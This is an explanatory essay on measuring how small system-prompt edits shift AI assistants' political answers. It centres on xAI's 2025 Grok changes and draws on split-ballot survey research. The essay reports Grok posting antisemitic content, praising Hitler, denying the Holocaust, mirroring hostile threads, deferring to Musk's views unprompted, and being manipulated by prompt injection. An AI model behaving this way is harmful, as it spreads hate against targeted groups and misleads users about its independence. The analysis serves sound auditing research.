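# Measuring how small changes in system prompts shift the political and extremist answers of AI assistants

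## System prompts and the Grok changes of 2025

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator of an AI assistant places before the user's message. The model reads it with every request, but users normally do not see it. Some are a single sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant", while those of commercial products can run to several pages and cover tone, the use of search, forbidden subjects and how to handle controversy. System prompts appeal to operators because they are quick to change. Retraining a model takes a lot of time and computing power, whereas a changed system prompt applies from the next request onwards, according to Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, cited in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

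In 2025 the company then known as xAI, founded by Elon Musk, changed the instructions of its assistant Grok several times within a few months. Some of Grok's political answers moved to the right, and on July 8 Grok published a string of antisemitic posts on X, the social network that belongs to the same company. A few words in the system prompt may partly explain this, though many people concluded that they explained all of it. Several things changed at once, nobody outside the company kept count of the answers, and the most famous sentence in the prompt may not have had the largest effect. The Grok record therefore mostly leaves open how far a few changed lines move an assistant's political answers and how one would establish this.

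### Models, runs and judges

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from all the text so far, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the question. The software then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same input can therefore lead to different answers, and each answer sampled this way is called a run. Runs hardly differ on simple arithmetic, but on abortion or immigration one may open with "Yes" and the next with "It depends", and the opening then shapes the rest of the answer. One screenshot from before an edit and another from after it are thus weak evidence that the edit changed the model's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025) similarly argue in *Don't Change My View*, a paper on detecting ideological steering, that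 without a proper statistical test it is difficult to say whether a different answer comes from chance or from a change in the system.

The system prompt acts through the same probabilities. Developers train their models to give weight to the operator's instructions, but no separate part of the model executes them like lines of a computer program. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," said Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, in the NPR report *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published by Michigan Public. An instruction can therefore affect subjects its author never considered, or have little effect on the intended one.

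The assistants people use consist of more than a model and a system prompt. Grok on X answers publicly under other people's posts. Its input includes the thread above the reply and often results from a search of the web or X, and a filter may block an answer before it is published. Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers mostly test the model without these additions, sending it text through a programming interface (API) with their own system prompt or none.

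In July 2025 xAI explained that when users asked its new model Grok 4 for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A test of the bare model without search would have missed this fault.

Measuring a shift also requires a judge, a person or model that scores each answer, for example from −2 (clearly left) to +2 (clearly right), with a separate mark for answers that take no side. A judge model receives the question, the answer and a written scoring instruction, and returns a score. It can score thousands of answers in about an hour. But because it is also a language model, its scores vary between runs and depend on its own prompt, so a careless scoring instruction can produce an apparent political shift when the assistant's answers have not changed.

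### Two unapproved edits

The first Grok edit to attract wide attention in 2025 came in February, when the prompt of the new Grok 3 contained an instruction to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. For a short time, Grok withheld answers saying that the two men spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had pushed the change without approval. According to Nolan, Babuschkin added that xAI had reverted the line and that Musk was not involved.

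The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates the first reports to February 23 and the reversal to February 24. It also describes a later change that received less notice. By April 13, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead answered that the largest source was difficult to identify. Because xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, outsiders could see that the answer had changed but could not tell whether an instruction, the model or the search results had caused the change.

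In May an employee, again acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt. The phrase refers to the false claim that a campaign to exterminate white South Africans is under way. Grok then brought up the subject repeatedly, along with a chant from the struggle against apartheid. Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month. xAI cited "an unauthorized modification" and later made its prompt public, Michigan Public reports. According to TechCentral, the company said it would publish its system prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub from then on. The repository covers both the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot that replies to users on X.

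The February and May edits each gave Grok a blunt instruction about a named subject, and its answers changed on that same subject. These edits are less informative than they look, because it is not surprising that an assistant talks about South Africa after someone has written South Africa into its instructions. The July edits instead concerned Grok's general attitude to the media and to political correctness, and they mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler.

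The decision to publish the prompts was the most useful result of the spring for later research, because it gave outsiders a dated series that they could feed back into the model. However, the series begins only after the February and May edits, and in July it turned out to be incomplete.

### The first half of July

This time xAI made the change. In June, Grok had stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 4, he announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

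xAI updated Grok's published instructions over that holiday weekend, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Michigan Public dates the update to Sunday, July 6, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Hansen, gives Monday. Two instructions drew immediate attention. The first was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", which Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) also quotes. The second was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", "as long as ...".

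Neither was entirely new. The prompt xAI had introduced about two months earlier already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, though Hansen judged the new text more aggressive. Users soon complained that Grok's answers leaned right. When one asked about electing more Democrats, Grok answered that this "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

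At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI made a further change that nobody outside the company could see. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it updated "an upstream code path" for @grok, meaning software that material passes through before the bot replies. The update introduced deprecated instructions, which were no longer supposed to be in use, and these changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours.

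The posts that made the affair famous appeared on Tuesday, July 8. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In one thread it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and pointed to the surname Steinberg on the account it had tagged. When users asked what it meant, it replied with antisemitic stereotypes. Under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right network Gab, a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. According to Engadget, Grok also made some Nazi references without any prompting by the user.

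xAI reacted in several ways on the same day. It deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. It also took action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in the words of a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes, and it began to remove the offending posts. By the afternoon Grok had apparently stopped giving text answers in public. This fits the company's account, since 16 hours from 11 p.m. is three in the afternoon.

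A longer explanation followed late on Friday, July 11. xAI wrote that it had carried out "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause. An ablation, in this context, means taking out part of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour goes away. The company identified these "operative lines":

- "You tell it like it is", followed in the same sentence by the assurance that Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
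- An instruction to grasp the "tone, context and language of the post" and to mirror them in the reply.
- A request to answer "just like a human" and to "keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to follow the tone and context of a post was especially harmful, because Grok prioritized matching earlier posts when it should have refused.

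These lines are separate from the "politically incorrect" line of July 6. The two are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* treats them more or less as one. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the "You tell it like it is" sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it, so a researcher who relied on that repository alone would have examined the wrong text for July 8. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

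xAI made further revisions within days. On July 11 it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources", including the mainstream media. In the revised prompt quoted in The Decoder's report on the apology, xAI tells Grok to use sources from all parties on controversial questions and extends the presumption of bias from the media to X users. It also lets Grok disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer. xAI again permits politically incorrect claims, but now requires them to have "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

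xAI had released Grok 4 on July 9. When users asked for its opinion on Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, though its system prompt did not tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked "Who do you" support, but gave a longer answer with a range of sources when asked "Who should one" support. On July 15 xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate edit addressed the surname problem by telling Grok to distrust third-party sources about its own identity.

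Reports differ on when the "politically incorrect" line came back. The Decoder found it in Grok 4's prompt on July 11, when xAI had removed it from Grok 3's, but elsewhere dates its return to July 15. The most likely explanation is that xAI kept separate prompts for different products and did not change them all at the same time. The line clearly did return, since MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the GitHub files after the July 15 revision, and the Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce also contains it.

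### Why the July posts do not isolate one sentence

xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler, xAI deleted the instruction, and Grok stopped. Each part of this popular account is accurate, but the sequence does not show that the instruction caused the praise, mainly because so much else changed between Sunday and Tuesday.

On July 6 xAI added at least two new lines, one on the media and one on politically incorrect claims. Either line, or the two combined, could have had an effect. On the night of July 7 the deprecated instructions were added too, with at least three more lines that xAI considers relevant. The timing somewhat supports the company's account. If the July 6 date is correct, the "politically incorrect" line had been in force for a day or more before the old instructions were added, and users reported a rightward tilt during that period. The worst posts came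 after the old instructions were added. But a day is a short time, and outrage on a social network takes some hours to spread.

The cause of any improvement is no easier to identify than the cause of the original problem, because xAI made several changes at about the same time. When it deleted the line, it also introduced a new block on hate speech, removed posts and suspended text replies. xAI later said that it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

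The effect of the wording also depended on the posts Grok was answering. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post will do little harm under a post about gardening, but under a post by a neo-Nazi it is close to an instruction to write like one. Grok on X answers whoever addresses it rather than a fixed list of questions, and as the news spread on July 8, a growing number of these people wanted to see it say something monstrous. The LessWrong commentary *No Grok No* raises another possibility, that Grok selected unreliable sources and trusted them too much, but does not decide between that and deliberate steering.

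The public also saw an unrepresentative sample of Grok's output, because people shared the shocking replies and not the dull ones. The rate of shocking replies before and after each change is unknown, and rates of rare answers are hard to estimate even under good conditions. The edits quite possibly made extremist answers many times more frequent, but part of the apparent jump may have come from more users looking for them.

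xAI's own ablations are the one piece of evidence that comes from an experiment on the actual system, and they deserve some weight. The mechanism is plausible, too: a request to mirror the thread explains well why the worst replies appeared in hostile threads. However, the company's statement names the lines it blamed and gives no figures. It does not say how many answers xAI generated, whether each line was harmful alone, or whether the "politically incorrect" line was among those it took out and put back. One should also bear in mind that leftover code was a more comfortable culprit for xAI than an instruction it had issued on purpose and wished to keep.

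If the line alone had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, one would expect something similar after the line was later restored. Neither of the two September accounts of Grok's summer, by The Decoder and the German technology site heise online, mentions a second outbreak on the scale of July 8. Offensive posts did occur again in August 2026, but the explanation in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) was that outsiders had injected text, with no edited instruction involved. This suggests that the line was not sufficient by itself. It may still have contributed in July, since conditions had changed when it returned, with Grok 4 in place of Grok 3, a hate-speech filter and, in at least one version, the demand for empirical evidence.

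### The New York Times replay

In September 2025 the New York Times published a more systematic comparison. Its reporters recreated older versions of Grok by running it through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. They asked each version the same 41 political questions, which came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*).

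By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on these topics, which doesn't show that its answers had moved. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* supports the claim that they had moved left and adds that the gap between the subject areas had grown.

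Right after the antisemitic posts, an initial update shifted Grok's answers markedly to the left, heise online reports, and xAI reversed this within days. For example, Grok said under the July 8 prompt that the number of genders is "potentially infinite", but under the July 11 prompt it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there are two.

The reporters also tested a version for business customers that runs without xAI's public instructions. On the same questions, this "Unprompted Grok" gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports this for the overall slant, but it is less clear that anyone chose the leftward movement on abortion and discrimination, which hardly fits Musk's declared aims. An instruction to doubt the media and reason independently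 apparently does not push all answers in one direction.

The replay is much better evidence than the screenshots from July. Every version of Grok received the same questions, so changes in what users asked cannot explain changes in the answers. The reporters chose the prompts, and they chose the questions before they knew the answers, so they could not select for shocking posts. The bare model also reads no thread, so nobody could use earlier posts to provoke it.

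On the minimum figures, the counts alone are weak evidence of a push to the right. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14, which makes 35 answers in total. If each of those 35 had been equally likely to move left or right, 21 or more would have moved right about 15% of the time. The division by subject is more convincing, because chance would not sort economic questions to one side and social questions to the other. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much each answer moved and on the number of runs behind it, which neither The Decoder nor heise online gives.

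One of the published examples shows a further difficulty. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the May 16 prompt replied that it could not say "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it named the left. The first answer takes no side, so the change was mainly in whether Grok answered, more than in which side it favored. The live Grok of June, which had annoyed Musk, did take a side and named the right, so the replayed prompt did not reproduce the answer that users had actually seen. The wording of the question, the thread, search, an intermediate edit or chance could account for the discrepancy.

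This limits how much the replay can explain about July 8. It contained no live threads, and the instructions that xAI blames operated on threads. The published prompts also lacked the sentence "You tell it like it is." An experimenter could fix both problems by adding the lines from xAI's statement to the July 6 prompt and including hostile threads in the input. The change of model on July 9 is another problem. If the Times used one model throughout, it measured the effect of the prompts but did not recreate the assistant as it was on each date. If it used a different model for some dates, the differences in its results are partly due to the models.

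The replay's main limitation is that it compares whole prompts. xAI changed the passages on the media, political incorrectness and independent judgement between May 16 and July 11, so the July 11 result reflects the combined effect of everything in the text. The comparison of July 6 with July 8 comes closest to testing a single sentence, provided that deleting the "politically incorrect" line was the only difference between the two published versions. In that case, the leftward shift that heise online describes between those versions would suggest that the line had a real effect on ordinary political answers, whatever part it played in the antisemitic posts. Settling this would require removing only that line from the July 6 prompt and asking both versions the same questions many times, with the version for each run chosen at random.

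## Split-ballot experiments in survey research

Survey researchers have used split-ballot experiments since at least 1940, because people's answers depend partly on how a question is worded. The researcher randomly divides a sample into two parts, gives each part a different version of a question and compares the answers, as NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* explains.

In January 2019, the Pew Research Center asked half of a sample of Americans whether plenty of "jobs" were available in their area and the other half whether plenty of "good jobs" were. According to Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, 60% said there were plenty of jobs and 48% said there were plenty of good jobs. Each respondent answered only one version, so nobody can observe how the word "good" affected any particular person. But the two halves can be compared because chance alone decided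 who got which version. Republicans, the unemployed and people in a bad mood are about equally common in both, as are people with traits the researchers never thought to measure. The 12-point gap therefore estimates how much the result for the whole sample would have changed if everyone had received one version instead of the other.

With 500 people in each random half and opinion evenly divided, chance produces a gap of more than six points about one time in twenty, even if the wording has no effect. This error can be calculated, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Comparing a poll in May with a differently worded poll in July adds an error that can't be calculated or reduced this way, because the news and the people answering may have changed along with the wording. The Grok screenshots of July 2025 have the same weakness.

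The gap also measures only the net change. If a new wording moves 20% of people to the left and 15% to the right, the gap is only five points, although 35% of the sample changed their answers.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

The best-known split ballot dates from 1940. The pollster Elmo Roper asked half of a sample, "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid". Donald Rugg published the result in 1941. As Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 54% of the first half would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second half would not allow them. The two figures should have been about the same, because a person who would forbid the speeches would logically also not allow them.

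These percentages apparently leave out people with no opinion. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which discusses Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's standard work on such experiments, gives 25% for allowing the speeches and 75% for not allowing them, which add up to 100. Leaving out the undecided makes the gap look somewhat larger. If 16% of each half had no opinion, the 75% who would not allow the speeches would be 63% of everyone in their half, the 54% who would forbid them would be 45%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to about 18. Unequal numbers of undecided people would matter more. If 30% were undecided in the "allow" half and 3% in the "forbid" half, about 52% of each half would oppose the speeches, and the apparent difference in opposition would come entirely from leaving out the undecided.

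A much later experiment suggests that such a large imbalance is unlikely. In *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018) used a Dutch website that recommends a party to voters based on their answers to policy questions. They randomly gave visitors positive or negative wordings, such as whether the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" or "banned from" the city centre, and analysed the answers of 31,112 people. For questions whose negative wording used a word like "banned", 4.1% gave no opinion on that wording, compared with 4.6% on the positive one. However, users of a political website in Utrecht do not represent Americans in 1940 well.

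Schuman and Presser repeated Rugg's experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark, nearly 80% were against forbidding the speeches and about 55% were for allowing them, which leaves a little over 20% who would forbid them and about 45% who would not allow them. Americans had become much more tolerant, and both figures had fallen by about 30 points since 1940, but the gap between them was about as wide as before. An analyst who compared the "not allow" figure of 1940 with the "forbid" figure of 1976 would have reported a fall of more than 50 points, about two fifths of it due to the change of verb.

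The asymmetry appears on some other subjects, but not all. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a large American survey that NORC conducts, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between blacks and whites, while 32% said it should not allow them. In the same survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, a difference of only one point. Schuman and Presser also found no difference between asking about "abortion" and asking about "ending a pregnancy". Frankovic regards double-digit wording effects as the exception, so one cannot assume that the 21-point difference applies to a new subject without testing it.

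One of several explanations of the asymmetry comes from Rugg, who thought that the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). This explanation fits questions about speeches better than questions about cigarette advertising, where Schuman and Presser found a similar effect.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, looked instead at people who do not care either way. Such people want neither to forbid the speeches nor to endorse them, so they would answer "no" to either question. That "no" counts as tolerance in the half of the sample asked about forbidding and as intolerance in the half asked about allowing. On Rugg's figures, 54% would forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them, which leaves 21% who endorse neither, exactly the size of the gap. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults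 supported the idea, as did a replication with about 300 housewives in Flanders by Waterplas, Billiet and Loosveldt (1988), in *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*.

Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, examined in more detail how people arrive at an answer. They measured how long respondents took to answer questions on medical and ethical issues, fitted a mathematical model to the "allow" answers, and checked whether it predicted the "forbid" answers. The model covers both the attitude a person holds in memory and the steps they go through to reach a response. On this account, both questions could draw on the same attitude, with the verb affecting only how people convert it into a yes or no.

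### "Welfare" and "the poor"

The General Social Survey regularly asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 and 1985 it randomly assigned respondents to different names for the same item. In 1984, 24.6% said the country was spending too little on "welfare", compared with 64.0% for "assistance to the poor" and 69.3% for "caring for the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19.3% for "welfare" and 64.7% for "assistance to the poor". *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) compared these results with polls going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points between the "welfare" and "poor" wordings.

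The average mixes two kinds of evidence. In one of the older polls, 951 people answered each item, so the same people probably rated both, and someone who has just been asked about the poor may answer differently about welfare. The 1984 and 1985 figures are stronger evidence because they come from separate random groups. With 471 people in the "welfare" group and 427 in the "assistance" group, the margin of error on the 1984 gap is roughly six points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of 39 points.

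Random assignment shows that the wording caused the difference, but not why. "Welfare" could be a less attractive name for the same thing or the name of a somewhat different thing. To investigate this, Smith compared how answers to each version were related to the respondents' other opinions. If two wordings measure the same attitude, they should be related to other attitudes in the same way, even if one attracts much less support. Smith measured these associations with gamma, which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

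Race may well influence opinions on public assistance, but it does not explain why spending on "welfare" is so much less popular than spending on the poor. Smith tested the popular explanation that "welfare" served as a code word for race, and found that people with more tolerant racial attitudes favoured more spending under either name, to about the same degree. Across 20 questions on racial attitudes, the average gamma was 0.228 for "welfare" and 0.237 for the poor in 1984, and 0.254 and 0.246 in 1985.

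The answers on taxes differed more. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to think their taxes too high (gamma −0.186), while those who opposed more spending on assistance to the poor were less likely to think so (+0.176). People who felt that public officials did not care about them tended to favour more help for the poor, but in 1984 they tended to oppose more welfare. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and bureaucracy, while "the poor" does so much less or not at all.

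This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 39-point gap itself. The tax relationship for "welfare" nearly disappeared in 1985 (−0.003), though Smith treated that year as an outlier because four of six surveys showed a significant link. The survey also had no direct question about government waste, so Smith had to infer the association from taxes and general alienation. Smith also mentioned in passing that "welfare" names a type of programme while "the poor" names the people it is for, and this difference could explain part of the gap.

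*The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1988) replicated the result with the 1986 survey and examined the other spending items. "Halting the rising crime rate" drew more support than "law enforcement", and "dealing with drug addiction" more than "drug rehabilitation". Of the five issues given a new label, three showed an effect in all three years. Only adding a positive verb before the subject had an effect less often, in two of six cases. In one of these, people were more willing to fund "solving the problems of" big cities than "assistance to" them.

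Rasinski's figures also show that the 1984 change of wording on cities had a larger effect on college-educated people than on people who had not finished high school. The share who wanted more spending rose from 17.9% to 51.0% among the college-educated, and from 30.0% to 49.3% among those who had not finished high school. If a phrase works by calling up associations, people who have more of them may react more strongly.

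### The main kinds of response effect

Survey researchers use the term "response effect" for any change in answers that comes from how they ask. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, organised their experiments around decisions every survey designer must make, such as whether to offer a middle option. The effects differ a good deal in size and reliability.

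The most familiar wording effect comes from a question's tone. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist these patients "in committing suicide", according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. Pew describes it as stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. It is hard to express as a single number because the obvious test is to count people who accept two opposite statements, and few pairs are complete opposites. Schuman and Presser pointed out, for example, that someone can reject both the view that it is hardly fair to bring children into the world and the view that children have a wonderful future ahead.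 They found the bias less clear-cut than earlier researchers had claimed. The practical remedy is to let respondents choose between two statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one.

The order of the options also matters. In telephone surveys, people tend to pick the last option they hear, and on paper or on screen, the first one they see. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports a 1982 experiment that asked people whether American oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. About 15% expected it to run out when interviewers read that option first, and about 28% when they read it last.

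Krosnick and Schuman tested whether firm opinions resist such effects, as most pollsters had assumed. In the oil question, the change of order multiplied the odds of expecting the oil to run out by about 2.4 among people who were "very certain" and 2.2 among the others. The shift in percentage points was smaller among the certain (9 against 18), but very few of them expected the oil to run out in either version, so their figure had less room to change. An experiment on abortion in 1979 did find a significantly smaller effect among people with firm views, but three repetitions of it did not. Over 27 experiments, the strength, importance and certainty of an attitude did not distinguish the people whom wording affected from those whom it did not. These results make it hard to explain response effects in general by the indifference of respondents.

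Offering a "don't know" option changes how many people take a side. When interviewers asked whether the courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, 6.8% volunteered that they did not know. When the question offered not having enough information as an answer, 29.0% chose it. Middle options also draw many respondents. Pew asked one group whether President Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the nation's problems. It gave another group the additional option "both", which 54% chose. For an AI assistant, an instruction that makes "it depends" more acceptable can similarly change how many answers take a side (engagement) without changing which side they take (stance).

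The remaining family is context, meaning the questions that come before. In an April 2019 telephone survey of 1,100 American adults, researchers accidentally asked the same question twice in each interview. The question was whether small businesses may refuse to serve gay and lesbian people on religious grounds. When it appeared among other questions on LGBTQ issues, 38% were in favour and 56% against, compared with 30% and 67% when it appeared among questions about refusing service to Jews, Muslims, African Americans and others.

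The answer scales also differed, with four steps in one place and yes or no in the other. But the order within each group of questions was random, so the effect of the scale can be separated from the effect of the neighbouring questions. When the item came first in its group, support was 42% in one place and 40% in the other. When a question about Muslims opened the second group, support was 24%. The neighbouring questions therefore explain most of the difference, and the scale explains very little.

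Context effects are also the least predictable. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) varied the order of two questions on political solidarity with Germany and with Europe in an online panel of 874 people. They found no effect on the answers, although earlier research had given reason to expect one.

### When two wordings describe two policies

A large difference between the answers to two questions is not always a wording effect in the strict sense. In a survey of 1,035 American adults published in March 2026, 45% supported "amnesty" for immigrants without legal status and 76% supported a "path to citizenship". *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) describes this as a 60-point swing "driven entirely by question wording".

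The full questions do not support that description. One was about a programme that would grant legal status to people who had entered the country illegally. The other was about citizenship for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least a decade, had paid taxes and had passed a background check. A person can consistently oppose the first policy and accept the second, so probably not all of the 51% whom Morris counts as contradicting themselves on immigration do so.

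There are two smaller problems. The figure of 60 is the change in the margin, from two points against to 58 points in favour, while the share of supporters rose by 31 points. Some respondents also received both versions, with unrelated questions in between, so the poll was not a clean split ballot.

The word "amnesty" may still have an effect of its own. To isolate it, a pollster would need to randomly assign each respondent one of four versions of the question, using either "amnesty" or "path to citizenship", with or without the three conditions. The pollster could then measure the effect of the label by comparing versions with the same conditions, and the effect of the policy by comparing versions with the same label.

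The two are not always this easy to separate. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question mentioned that there might be thousands of US casualties. Both versions described the same action, but the longer one drew attention to possible deaths and injuries. "Good jobs" differs from "jobs" by one word and plainly means something else. The number of changed words is therefore a bad guide to how much the meaning has changed. This is also true of the Grok edits. Telling the assistant to treat the media as biased changes its task, so any shift in its answers is partly a result of following the instruction.

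### Working rules

The margin of error that pollsters usually publish, about three points for a sample of 1,000, covers only chance in the selection of respondents. Survey methodologists use the term total survey error for everything that can separate a result from what the researcher wanted to know, including people who cannot be reached or refuse to answer, the wording and order of the questions, the interviewer, and the later coding of the answers. A bigger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. Even a million respondents would not remove the gap between answers to a question about "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor", though the researcher could measure that gap more precisely.

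The main rule for experiments is to change one thing at a time and assign the versions to respondents at random. The random assignment needs checking because it can fail. Rasinski had to weight the General Social Survey data to correct for faults in how the survey had distributed its versions. Before looking at the effect of wording, Kamoen and colleagues compared their groups by age, gender, education and interest in politics and found no differences between them.

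Researchers should also use several questions on a subject. Smith warned that someone who saw only the "welfare" item might conclude that Americans were callous towards the poor, while someone who saw only the other item might expect strong support for existing programmes. Neither item is the correct one. In *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, Schuman (2012) describes two opposite mistakes in reading such results. "Survey fundamentalism" is taking a percentage as a literal picture of public opinion, and "survey cynicism" is dismissing all polls because a clever wording can supposedly produce any result.

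Schuman had to deal with this in practice as director of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center. A medical research society wanted a poll on the use of animals from pounds in experiments, and the results were likely to influence legislation. Schuman accepted on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questions. The two sides agreed on most of them, but in two cases they could not, so Schuman gave each side's wording to a random part of the sample. The wording made little difference to the answers in one case but a clear difference in the other, and the two sides then had to decide how to report it.

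Finally, researchers have to publish the exact wording with the result. Pew publishes the full text and order of its questions, and repeats both when measuring change over time. Without the text of the "amnesty" and "citizenship" questions, a reader of the 2026 poll could not have known that the two questions described different policies.

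## What makes an edit small

The July 2025 edits to Grok's instructions were small in that they took up only a few lines. An edit can also be small because it hardly changes what the instructions mean, or because it hardly changes what the assistant is allowed to say. Much of the surprise when a "small" edit has a large effect comes from confusing these three senses.

### Characters, meaning and permission

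The easiest way to measure the size of an edit is to count the changed characters. Software counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and usually divides the total by the length of the text. For example, deleting "not" and a space from "Do not take sides on contested political questions" removes only four characters but reverses the instruction. The rewording "On political issues where opinion is divided, remain impartial" asks for much the same thing as the original, though it keeps only two of the eight words.

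Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tested whether this distance predicts how often answers change. They made five variants of each of a set of maths problems and factual questions. Two variants changed the wording (by paraphrase or synonyms), and three changed only the presentation (by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence). Paraphrasing and inserting an irrelevant sentence changed the text by almost the same amount on average (0.480 and 0.485). But among variants at equal distance from the original, wording changes altered the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation changes.

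That gap may be somewhat too large. A fairly small model checked whether each paraphrase still had the same correct answer, while a mechanical check ensured that the presentation variants kept every number and question word. Any faulty paraphrase that the model missed would inflate the gap. Excluding the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points. None of the questions were political. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of changed characters determines the effect.

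Meaning is harder to measure because a label can carry a judgement as well as name its subject. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues compared questions about "undocumented migrants" with otherwise identical questions about "illegal immigrants". The two phrases refer to largely the same people, but the researchers do not treat them as strictly equivalent because each describes those people differently. An edit can also leave the question unchanged and add information about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the questioner identifies as "a progressive Democrat" in one condition and "a conservative Republican" in another, then asks the same question.

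Finally, many lines in a system prompt set limits on answers without describing any particular answer. The single "politically incorrect" sentence that xAI gave Grok allowed a whole class of claims, provided they were well substantiated, but did not require any of them. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes xAI's later line on demands for partisan answers, which also grants a permission: "you may ignore those user-imposed restrictions". Changing one word, "may" to "must", would turn that permission into a duty. By contrast, correcting the year the company was founded changes the prompt's meaning without permitting anything new.

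How much a line permits also depends on the rest of the prompt. A line that allows politically incorrect claims adds little if another line already allows them, but a lot if the prompt previously told the assistant to avoid offence. Researchers therefore have to compare whole prompts, even when the edit is a single sentence.

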